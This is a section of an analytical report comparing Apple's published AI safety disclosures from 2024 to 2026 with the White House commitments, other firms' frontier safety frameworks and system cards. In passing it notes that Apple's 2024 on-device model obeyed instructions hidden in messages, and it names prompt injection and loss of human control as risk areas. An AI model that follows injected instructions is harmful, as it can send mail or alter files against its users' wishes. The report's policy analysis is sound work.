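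Lack of space is a poor explanation. Elsewhere in the report, Apple gives each model's scores on general knowledge and mathematics to two decimal places and breaks down graders' preferences by language group. It also reports unfavorable results, acknowledging that its server model trails OpenAI's GPT-4o and the larger of the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The report shows that compressing the on-device model cut its score on a general knowledge test from 67.8 to 64.4, but it includes no equivalent check on whether compression weakened the safety training.

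Apple stopped publishing the safety figures just as it gave outside developers access to the model, and it has not explained why. Its lead may have shrunk as other developers improved. It may also have decided that a single rate meant little across 16 languages. That would be a reasonable objection to the 2024 figures, but also a good reason to publish several rates.

### The 2026 overview

Apart from the principles, the safety section of Apple's June 2026 overview is three sentences long. Apple first says its taxonomy helps it identify sensitive content, but does not name any categories or say how many there are. It then lists its methods: safety training in several languages, guardrail models for particular languages, and human red-teaming refined by native speakers. Finally, it says it is still working to align its models with its approach to responsible AI, and that the latest ones "show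 significant progress".

Apple doesn't say what it made progress on or what it compared the results with. The progress could be a fall in the violation rate from 6 percent to 3, for example, or better coverage of Turkish. Apple was far more exact about quality in the same overview, where it gave the share of prompts on which graders preferred each new model to its predecessor. It lists the graded qualities as following instructions, truthfulness, presentation and, for pictures, image understanding. Truthfulness has some bearing on safety, but the list doesn't include harmfulness.

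The 2026 overview lacks four things that the June 2024 overview included: a chart of violation rates, a chart of graders' preferences on safety prompts, the 99 percent figure for summaries, and an admission that the safety benchmark was limited. The June 2024 overview is a fairer comparison than the full technical reports of 2024 and 2025, which are naturally longer, because it is the same kind of document and was written for the same occasion.

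The 2026 models also do things that earlier tests didn't cover. Apple describes AFM 3 Cloud Pro as suited to agentic tool use and shows photorealistic pictures from ADM 3 Cloud, but it doesn't mention a safety test designed for either. The gap matters most for agents. In 2024 Apple found that its small model would obey instructions buried in a message, and in 2025 it listed prompt injection among the risks inherent in such models. A summary feature that obeys such instructions produces a bad summary, but an agent might send an email or change a file. Apple has published nothing to show whether the new models resist these attacks, though it may well have tested for this thoroughly.

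The technical report Apple promised, which was to include updated evaluations, had not appeared by early December 2026, so no fuller safety section is available. Apple said the published quality figures reflected models still in development, which it would keep improving during the beta period, so the versions on people's phones today may behave differently.

Simon (2026), an outsider, notes in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* that Apple has published no model card for AFM 3 Core Advanced and assembles one from observation. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he watched the model run on a Mac with the operating system's tools, without opening the model files. He found a separate safety process containing two models of 300 million parameters each. Going by their names, one classifies requests as safe or unsafe and the other screens images. He also found references in the system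 log to a program that cleans up text and a list of forbidden output, which may be related to the 2025 overrides list.

The safety process took up about 0.7 of the 2.0 gibibytes of memory in use, roughly a third. That is a significant amount on a consumer device, and it is evidence that Apple has implemented the guardrails described in its overview. Simon adds that the separate design would let Apple update the guardrails without changing the main model. His observations don't show how often the guardrails let harmful prompts through or block harmless ones.

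He also notes that Apple's guide for developers advises against using the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. So Apple discloses some limits on what the model can do well, but in instructions to programmers and not in its account of safety. Readers who want to know what harm the model might do still have to rely on what Apple published in 2024.

### What each generation disclosed

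The table combines Apple's overview and technical report for 2024. It uses the technical report for 2025 and the overview for 2026.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxonomy** | 12 categories, 51 subcategories; five entries named | 6 categories, 58 subcategories; three areas named | Mentioned, with no numbers or names |
| **Methods** | Data filtering, share of safety training data, guardrail models, red-teaming procedure | Tests of models and features, guardrail models, red-teaming by locale, overrides list | Multilingual safety training, guardrail models and red-teaming, in one sentence |
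| **Results** | Violation rates for 12 models, preferences on safety prompts, one figure for sensitive content in summaries | None | None; "significant progress" |
| **Risk areas** | Offensive and illegal content, bias, self-harm, factual errors, prompt injection | Offensive and sensitive content, bias, hallucination (made-up facts), prompt injection | "Sensitive content" |
| **CBRN, hacking or loss of control** | Not mentioned in the safety section | Not mentioned in the safety section | Not mentioned in the safety section |
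| **Outside testers** | External red-teaming crowds, unnamed | External human evaluators, unnamed | Native speakers; not clear whether external |
| **Limitations** | Weakness to prompt injection, lost nuance in summaries, limits of the safety benchmark | Hallucination and prompt injection as general risks; unsuitable as a general-knowledge chatbot | None in the safety section |

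## How Apple scored against its commitments

Apple met 4 of the 30 requirements (13.3 percent) that Wang and colleagues drew from the White House commitments, the lowest score among the sixteen companies that signed. OpenAI scored highest with 25 (83.3 percent), and the average was 53.3 percent. The scores cover what companies had published by 31 December 2024. Apple had clearly published far less than the leaders, but its last place is less certain than the gap suggests, because several of its zeros are debatable and half the companies received four points for a promise that didn't apply to them.

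### How the scoring worked

The commitments are loosely worded, so the four researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a phrase in the White House text. The commitment on public reporting was split into seven indicators, and the one on bug bounties into only two. For each company, the researchers gathered blog posts, technical reports, model cards, product policies and safety frameworks. They also ran a scripted search with a language model to find documents they had missed. They accepted evidence only from the company itself, which ruled out press reports, leaks and outside tests. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Apple meant its 2024 language models.

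Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is easier to agree on yes-or-no questions than on finer scales. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The 117 disagreements average roughly seven per company, the same as the gap between Apple and the companies just above it.

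A zero means the search didn't find sufficient published evidence. It doesn't mean the company broke its promise, since most of the commitments don't require it to publish anything. Most of the sixteen companies, including Apple, scored zero on protecting model weights, and Wang and colleagues accept that companies can have good security reasons for saying little. They also point out that for each weight-security indicator, at least one company published enough to earn the point.

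The study's figures are slightly inconsistent. The average is 52 percent in the abstract of the latest version and 54 percent in the abstract of the conference paper by Wang and colleagues, but 53.3 percent in the body of both. The 53.3 percent figure matches the detailed scores in the latest version, which are higher for Palantir and Scale AI than those in the text. Apple's total is the same throughout.

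### Where Apple gained and lost points

| Commitment | Apple | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information | 1 of 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 0 of 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 0 of 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 0 of 4 | 92% |
| Reporting in public | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 2 of 4 | 55% |
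| Using AI on large problems | 0 of 3 | 35% |

Apple earned four points, two of which all sixteen companies earned. One was for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a federal agency set up. The other was for reporting what their models can do, which companies have strong commercial reasons to do anyway.

Apple's other two points were for research. The scorers gave one for its published papers on AI safety, citing a paper on making language models produce less toxic text, and the other for its privacy research together with Private Cloud Compute. Anthropic, which came second overall, didn't get the privacy point.

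The scorers gave these reasons for the main refusals:

- **Red-teaming.** Apple described both manual and automatic red-teaming but, according to the scorers, didn't mention which risk areas it covered. It used outside participants, but the scorers did not think its account amounted to a detailed programme of external red-teaming.
- **Bug bounty.** Apple had extended its existing bounty to Private Cloud Compute, but the scorers did not count that as covering AI systems.
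- **Image labels.** Apple had announced that it would label generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it did so.
- **Limitations.** The only limitation the scorers found in Apple's technical report was about using language models as graders, and did not concern Apple's own models.
- **Adversarial testing.** Apple described its red-teaming methods without giving the results.
- **Trust and safety.** Apple has a Responsible AI team, but the scorers found nothing about the team's resources or authority.
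- **Education.** Apple's Developer Academy teaches AI, but not to workers in general or the wider public.

The scorers found no relevant evidence for most of the rest. Apple was the only one of the sixteen companies that had not published uses it ruled out or advised against.

OpenAI, one of the leaders, also lost points for failing to report its model's limitations and appropriate uses, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

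### Whether the refusals hold up

Apple signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed more than fifteen months before it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but don't adjust for it. The short time reasonably excuses some of the zeros, since it takes a while to add a new class of flaw to a bug bounty or build labels into a product. But it is a weak reason for the missing list of inappropriate uses, because Apple published a long technical report three days after it signed, and a page on such uses would have been a small addition.

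The scorers denied Apple credit for internal red-teaming because they mistakenly thought it hadn't mentioned risk areas. In fact, Apple assigned its red-teamers categories from its safety taxonomy. But the scoring criteria also require internal red-teaming to cover national security, which Apple doesn't mention, so the scorers could have denied credit for that reason instead.

The decision to deny Apple the point for external red-teaming is harder to defend. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI got the same point for taking part in a single event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Apple doesn't mention independent experts in its account of its procedure, but readers learn more about method from that account than from a company's attendance at an event.

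Apple's oddest zero is for safety evaluations, because the justification begins "Apple reports safety evaluations" and then describes them. Apple probably lost the point because the criteria count only evaluations of severe risks, such as CBRN risks and threats to children. The scorers gave that reason for denying Cohere and IBM the same point, and they probably applied it to Apple without stating it.

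The criterion is stricter than the promise, which covers only the safety evaluations a company conducted. A company that never tested whether its models could help with weapons has no such results to report. It may have broken its separate promise to red-team for such risks, but Apple had already lost a point for that.

If Apple got all three of these points, it would have 7 of 30, or 23 percent. The next lowest companies had 11, or 37 percent.

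A generous reader could give Apple three more points, bringing it to 10. Apple admits in its report that its on-device model was open to prompt injection, which is a limitation of a specific model. The violation rates in the same report look like results of adversarial testing. Amazon got the point for marking AI-generated sound because its flagship models produced no sound, and neither did the Apple language models that the scorers chose as its flagship. Apple would draw level with the companies on 11 only if the bounty for Private Cloud Compute also counted as covering AI. Drawing level would therefore take seven reversals in Apple's favour and none for any other company. But other companies would gain from a more lenient reading too. Adobe, one of those on 11, lost the point for internal red-teaming because its risk areas were unclear, just as Apple did.

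The provenance points distort the ranking more. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and IBM, had no models that made images or sound, and the scorers gave each of them all four provenance points by default. These companies hadn't broken the promise, but they hadn't done anything to keep it either. Leaving these four indicators out for every company is a simple way to test the effect.

Wang and colleagues scored every company on all 30 indicators, but five of the eight commitments cover only certain models, and which models they cover depends on the version Apple signed. The other three commitments apply to Apple whichever version it signed, and they account for eleven of the indicators.

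| Way of counting | Apple | Lowest of the others |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Apple credited for both kinds of red-teaming and for safety evaluations | 7 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Provenance left out | 4 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Both changes together | 7 of 26 | 7 of 26 |
| Only the commitments without a limit on which models they cover | 3 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

These calculations test how robust the ranking is, but they do not replace a new study. The fourth row overstates Apple's standing, because Apple had an image generator and could have earned the provenance points. Adobe, one of the two companies Apple would tie with in that row, earned all four of its provenance points by labelling content.

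On the eleven indicators that certainly applied to it, Apple ties with Adobe, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Stability AI. On the other nineteen it has 1 point, and no other company has fewer than 8. Apple's unusually low score therefore comes almost entirely from commitments whose scope depends on which version it signed. If it signed the July 2023 version, it is fair to object that Wang and colleagues scored it on things it had never promised. If it signed the September version, as seems more likely, that objection is much weaker, though it is still unclear whether that version covered Apple's 2024 server model. Apple compares poorly with the leaders under either version, since OpenAI and Google each earned 9 of the 11 points that certainly applied to Apple.

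### Image labels since 2024

Apple's practice has changed most on provenance. In June 2024, Craig Federighi said that Apple would "mark up the metadata" of pictures from Image Playground, as reported in iMore's *Apple to follow TikTok lead on AI-generated content*. Wang and colleagues declined to credit this plan without evidence that Apple had carried it out. Later coverage by 9to5Mac treats the marking as existing practice. Metadata is a weak label because it is stored alongside the picture in the file, and a screenshot doesn't copy it.

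In June 2026 Apple announced a stronger measure, an invisible SynthID watermark on every picture from the new Image Playground, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026). Google's SynthID technology embeds the signal in the image itself. Apple says that photos adjusted with Apple Intelligence will carry the watermark too, and PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) confirms that this includes real photographs edited with the new tools. Marking edited photos is valuable because a real photo with one altered detail can mislead people more easily than a wholly invented scene.

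Apple also deserves credit for the timing. It introduced the stronger mark with the new Image Playground, the first version that can make photorealistic pictures. The White House promise clearly covers such pictures, though Apple could have argued that the promise exempted its earlier cartoon-style ones.

Apple would therefore have a good claim to the point for marking images today. Its position on the three other provenance indicators is weaker:

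- **A checking tool.** Nothing in Apple's announcement offers one. A SynthID detector might find the mark, but OpenAI has also adopted SynthID, as 9to5Mac notes, so finding it may not reveal whose model made the picture.
- **Shared standards.** At the end of 2024, eight of the sixteen companies had models that made images or sound. Six of them sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops an industry standard for labelling content. Apple and Stability AI did not. By using SynthID, Apple has adopted a technology it shares with competitors, but that is different from helping to write a standard.
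- **Sound.** Apple announced no comparable mark for AI-generated audio. This matters less for Siri's default voices, which are exempt, than it would for a tool that could imitate a particular person.

Apple has also worked on the opposite problem, proving that a photograph is genuine. Engadget's *Apple may introduce a photo authentication tool in iOS 27* describes a feature called Reference Image, which users would have to switch on in the iPhone's camera before taking a picture. It was still in beta, and Engadget warned that it might not be in the public release. It could help journalists and courts, but it would not satisfy the promise of a checking tool, because a photo without the proof could be fake or taken with the setting off.

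### The bug bounty

Apple runs one of the most generous bug bounties in the industry. When it overhauled the programme in October 2025, it doubled the top award to $2 million and said it had paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020. Whether the programme meets the White House commitment depends on whether someone who finds unsafe behaviour in an AI model can receive any of this money.

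Apple extended the bounty to its AI servers before the study's cut-off. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* listed rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an intruder's code on the servers, $250,000 for one that exposes a user's requests, and $50,000 for an accidental leak caused by a faulty set-up. These are all breaches of security or privacy, and getting the server model to explain how to make a nerve agent would be neither.

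The same announcement shows that Apple can be open when it wants outsiders to check a claim. Apple published a security guide, the source code of key components, and software that lets researchers run a copy of the server system on a Mac. Researchers can look for ways user data might escape and confirm that the servers run the published software. The copy runs demonstration models supplied by Apple, so researchers can use it to check the privacy promise but not to test how Apple's own server models respond to dangerous requests.

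As of October 2026, Apple still listed no reward category for harmful output, bias or getting round a model's safety training. It still offers rewards for Private Cloud Compute, mostly on the same terms. Apple's guidelines require an "exploitable security bug" that could threaten real users, though the company will consider any issue with a security impact, even if it fits no category. A prompt that only produced dangerous advice probably wouldn't qualify, but a hidden instruction that made Siri AI send someone's messages to a stranger could well do so, because that would also be a security failure.

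Other companies had gone further by the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues credited Anthropic for an invitation-only bounty programme for model safety flaws, including jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request, and Google for expanding its existing bounty programme to cover attacks specific to generative AI.

Apple has a practical reason to hesitate. In August 2026 it limited bug bounty submissions after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Apple relies mainly on people to check reports, and its guidelines already let it stop processing a researcher's reports for 180 days after repeated ineligible submissions. Inviting the public to report every bad answer from Siri would make the backlog far worse. An invitation-only programme like Anthropic's would avoid most of that problem, and Apple could limit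 it to a few serious kinds of failure.

### Child protection, limits and permitted uses

Eleven of the sixteen companies earned the point for protecting children. Most did so by working with organisations such as Thorn, which fights child sexual exploitation, or by blocking or reporting abuse material. The scorers found no relevant evidence for Apple. The criterion concerned the misuse of AI to exploit children. Apple's Communication Safety feature detects and blurs nude images on a child's device, but screening the pictures children receive is not evidence that an image generator would refuse to make abusive ones.

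Apple's model reports don't fill this gap. None of the taxonomy entries Apple has named since 2024 mentions children, although its category for illegal activities presumably covers abuse material. The omission became more serious in 2026, when Apple gave users a tool for making photorealistic pictures and editing photos of real people. Apple may well have strong protections against abuse material, and briefly describing them would give criminals little help.

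Apple has made clearer progress on permitted uses. Wang and colleagues gave Google, Scale AI and Stability AI the point for inappropriate uses because they had policies similar to Apple's Acceptable Use Requirements for developers, so Apple would now have a good case for it too. But these rules bind developers, and they do little to help an ordinary user decide whether to trust Siri AI with a medical question.

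Apple has also been more specific about what its on-device model is for. It warns against using the model as a general-knowledge chatbot or for mathematics and code. These warnings would probably earn the points for limitations and appropriate use if the scorers still treated the on-device model as part of Apple's flagship. They would count for less if the scorers chose AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model Apple presents as suited to complex reasoning, because Apple has published no comparable list of that model's limits.

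Apple's case on test results has weakened. The arguments for crediting it with safety evaluations and adversarial testing both rely on violation rates from 2024, which Apple has not updated for its newer models.

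## Frontier safety frameworks and Apple's lack of one

Companies that signed the White House commitments promised to look for dangerous abilities in their new models, but they did not promise to decide beforehand what they would do if they found any. Developers make that decision in a frontier safety framework, and Apple hasn't published one.

### How a framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) is a useful example, partly because Google helped Apple build its newest models.

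Google begins by choosing four areas of risk to track: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and a combined area for AI that speeds up AI research or undermines human control. Other Google policies cover other risks.

For each danger, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need for that. In simplified form, the main thresholds are:

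| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | helps people with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
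| Faster AI research | has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automated AI research | can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a research organisation, for how well a company protects a model's weights. Someone who steals the weights can remove the safety training, so Google recommends stronger protection for more dangerous abilities. Google's own addition to the scale, Level 2+, adds defences against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

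Google tests a new frontier model against the thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the tests on a later version if that version is noticeably more capable and the change could undermine the earlier finding that the risk was acceptable. Google also sets alert thresholds, intended to give warning before a model reaches the main thresholds. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and computing time, because a model that fails a task without them may succeed with them.

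If a model is below every threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If a model reaches one of the misuse thresholds, Google has to develop safeguards, which may include refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. Google then tests whether the safeguards work and writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Google may release such a model only after "the appropriate governance function", which the framework doesn't identify, accepts the remaining risk. That body can consider how widely Google plans to release the model and whether competitors already offer something equally capable with weaker safeguards. For misuse risks, Google needs these safeguards only for external release, so it can keep using and developing the model internally without them.

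Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is clearer about who decides and when. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model.

### Who has published one

METR is a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a frontier safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

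METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting a release in nine, but Cohere's and NVIDIA's have neither. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR still counts it, so a company can evidently write its framework around the harms its own products might cause.

The total was still twelve when the research centre GovAI discussed Anthropic's latest rewrite of its policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The documents have changed more than the total. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, Google updated its framework in April, and Meta has a newer document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

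Eight of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments are on METR's list. The other eight are Apple, Adobe, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple's absence is therefore not unusual among the signatories, but the companies closest to it in size, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, all have a framework.

Most of the twelve published their frameworks after signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Apple never signed. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), they agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would consider those risks intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks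 below their thresholds.

Apple isn't on the government's list of the original sixteen signatories. Four more companies joined later, and METR's two lists together name all twenty, without Apple. Apple had a reasonable excuse in May 2024, because it didn't unveil Apple Intelligence until three weeks after the summit. But it could have joined later, since the government was still adding names to its page on the commitments in February 2025.

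Apple was also not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which leading developers work on common safety methods. In *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, the Forum listed six members, all with frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Samsung is the closest comparison to Apple because it also makes phones with built-in AI. It signed the commitments at Seoul and later published its five-page *AI Safety Framework*, which it says it announced around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Samsung says in *AI Ethics* that it fulfilled its "Seoul AI Business Pledge", but the UK government's list uses a different name for the commitments.

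Samsung's document describes a process for on-device AI. Staff test each model on public benchmarks for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and attack it in an isolated environment. They report the problems to the model's developers and test it again after the developers respond. The remedies include retraining the model or choosing a safer one. The document also names the team in charge, but it sets no threshold for dangerous capabilities, gives no rule for halting a release and reports no results. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it separately from the twelve.

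Apple disclosed more about its testing in 2024 than Samsung's framework does, describing its red-teaming in detail and publishing violation rates. If Apple published a similar framework, readers would learn little more about what its models can do.

### How much a framework is worth

Companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them later. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. The highest overall grade was a C+.

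| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute doesn't grade Apple in the index. Even if it did, the index wouldn't have covered Apple's third generation of models, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, five days before Apple announced them.

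Seven reviewers gave the grades: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Six are academics, and Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of them have serious concerns about advanced AI and that the institute has long called for aggressive action. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven disagreed.

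The reviewers' main complaint about frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. The Future of Life Institute also reports that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay development and release in only two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have catastrophic risk under control, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If several companies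 are racing and some have poor safeguards, Anthropic promises no delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" one.

Anthropic's reason is that a company that stopped alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change and argues that some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI also thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments a company won't follow in practice.

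That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also shows that readers could not rely much on the original promise, which lasted less than two and a half years. In the same rewrite, Anthropic strengthened its disclosure by introducing the regular risk reports, and it must now also say where it has redacted the public version. A framework from Apple would be more valuable for the disclosures it required than for any promise to halt a release.

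### The argument that Apple doesn't need one

Companies write frontier safety frameworks for a narrow class of risks. The Frontier Model Forum considers them most useful where a model adds to the danger from existing tools and there is a credible way for it to cause severe, widespread harm that could be sudden or irreversible. A misleading notification summary or a biased image can cause harm without meeting these criteria.

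One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Apple's 3-billion-parameter phone model is very unlikely to meet it. Apple considers the model unsuitable even for basic mathematics, so it would be a poor guide to a complicated laboratory procedure.

Apple's 2025 server model was more capable, but it was probably well short of expert level too. Apple acknowledged that the model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4o. In METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, GPT-4o scores 57.4 percent on a test of laboratory protocols, while human experts score 79 percent. On a second test, GPT-4o scores 20 percent and the average expert scores 38.4 percent. If Apple's model also trailed GPT-4o on these tests, it was even further below the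 experts.

Apple's defenders can also argue that someone planning an attack would choose a more capable model from another company. Google's reviewers can use the same reasoning when they decide whether to release a model. But Google doesn't use it to set its misuse thresholds, which are based on how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if developers judge themselves only against one another, the level of risk they accept can gradually rise, which it calls "risk creep."

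Apple's wealth weakens the argument that it should be excused because frameworks are a burden. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but Apple is hardly one of them. Although some of its models are small, it has far more money than several of the companies on METR's list.

On this evidence, Apple probably didn't need a full framework for its 2024 and 2025 models. But that conclusion relies on Apple's general benchmarks and on tests of other companies' models. Apple could make it much firmer by testing its own models for dangerous abilities and publishing the results.

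### A shorter alternative

METR's template shows how little Apple would need to write. A developer using it can treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if the model meets three conditions:

- It scores below the leading models of an earlier date, such as early 2024, on general tests.
- It scores well below human experts and those leading models on inexpensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
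- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

The developer publishes the scores with each release and names the person or team responsible for the tests. If a model fails any of the three conditions, the developer tests it more thoroughly and adds any safeguards the results show are needed. METR's *Published company policies* describes the organisation's templates as illustrations rather than recommendations.

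Apple could fit its version on a page or two. It already runs many general benchmarks before each release, so a few more would add little work. Publishing the scores probably wouldn't help its competitors much, since the tests in the template aren't Apple's own.

Such a statement would have limits. METR calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities", and a model may score badly because its testers didn't try hard enough. Apple would also have to choose its cut-offs carefully. A current server model could beat the leading models of early 2024 without being dangerous, but it would then fail the first condition and Apple would have to do the more thorough tests. If Apple kept raising the cut-off to match the latest frontier models, though, it would be allowing the risk creep that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

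The template also allows a less demanding method, in which a developer can sometimes show that its model lacks a dangerous ability by comparing its general performance with that of another model whose tests are already public. Apple could have done this in 2024 and 2025, but its published results for 2026 include no outside models to compare with.

Apple should test the phone models without their guardrails as well as with them. Frameworks require companies to protect weights from theft, but Apple sends them to every phone that runs the models. Anyone who managed to extract the weights could use the models without the separate safety process and might be able to remove their safety training. The 3-billion-parameter model would probably be harmless even then. The 20-billion-parameter model probably would be too, but this is less certain because Apple has published less about what it can do.

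### Whether AFM 3 Cloud Pro changes the case

The claim that Apple's models are far below the thresholds is weakest for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's model for complex reasoning and agentic tool use. Google DeepMind lists agency, tool use and reasoning among the general abilities it has to evaluate when assessing severe risks. The developer of a model that is good at these has a reason to check whether the model is dangerous, though it may not be.

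The model's origins are another reason. In a joint statement with Apple in January, Google (2026) said that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* reports that Apple's five new models are distilled from unspecified Gemini models. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the answers of another, usually larger model. Distilling from Gemini would be consistent with Craig Federighi's statement that Apple uses none of Google's customer-facing models.

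If Google tested the original Gemini models and found them below every threshold, Apple's model, which imitates them, is probably also below, unless Apple's further training made it more capable. If one of the originals reached a threshold, Apple's model might have some of the same ability without the safeguards Google puts around its own products. The joint statement doesn't identify the Gemini models or mention safety tests, so outsiders can't tell from it which is the case.

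Apple would also find it harder than most companies to add the usual safeguards if AFM 3 Cloud Pro reached a threshold. Google's options include monitoring how people use a model and taking action against their accounts, but the privacy design of Private Cloud Compute rules out much of that for Apple. Apple could still run guardrail models, much like the classifiers Anthropic uses against weapons requests, that check each request as it arrives and keep no record. But it would have trouble spotting someone who spread a dangerous project over many harmless-looking questions. Apple therefore has more reason than its competitors to show that the model is below the thresholds.

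A frontier safety framework would do little about prompt injection, the more immediate risk from an AI agent. An attack could hurt many users without causing the kind of catastrophe that frameworks cover, so Apple would need to test for prompt injection and report on it separately. Center for AI Policy's *Apple Intelligence* (2024) warned of this risk the day after Apple unveiled the first generation of Apple Intelligence. The group was also disappointed that Apple hadn't discussed safety testing at the launch.

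Apple still has no obvious need for a policy as lengthy as Anthropic's or Google's. But it should say whether anyone has tested if AFM 3 Cloud Pro can help with weapons and cyberattacks, what the results were, and what score would lead Apple to withhold a successor. If Apple's partner Google has already run these tests, Apple may only need Google's permission to publish the results.

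## Apple's reports beside other developers' system cards

Other developers' documents show what Apple could reasonably have published with its newest models. Google's documents on Gemma 4, a family of small models released in 2026, provide a comparison from the low end of the market. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, provides one from the high end. Anthropic announced upgrades to both models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but the September card came out in the same month that Apple released its models to the public.

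Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and computer security. Anthropic gives Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Google DeepMind describes its Gemma 4 models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) and in a model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, which also covers the smaller sizes. The table compares both with Apple's June 2026 overview and Anthropic's card.

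| | Apple's third generation | Gemma 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of the safety discussion** | About 270 words | About 650 words in the technical report | About 125 pages, in a card of more than 200 |
| **Risk areas** | "Sensitive content" and bias, with no list | Child abuse material, dangerous content, sexual content, hate speech, harassment | Weapons, hacking, automated AI research, misalignment, child safety, self-harm, eating disorders, bias, elections, misuse of agents, prompt injection |
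| **Safety results in numbers** | None | None | Yes, in most areas |
| **Dangerous-capability tests** | None mentioned | No results; a reference to Google's framework | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI research, manipulation |
| **Outside testers** | Native speakers; not clear whether external | None mentioned for safety | METR and others |
| **Known limitations** | None listed | General weaknesses of language models | Specific faults, including where the model got worse |
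| **Intended uses** | Described feature by feature | Listed | Described in general terms |
| **Prohibited uses** | In separate terms for developers | No list | In a separate usage policy |
| **Architecture** | Design in outline; sizes of the phone models only | Sizes, layers and number of training chips | Not given |
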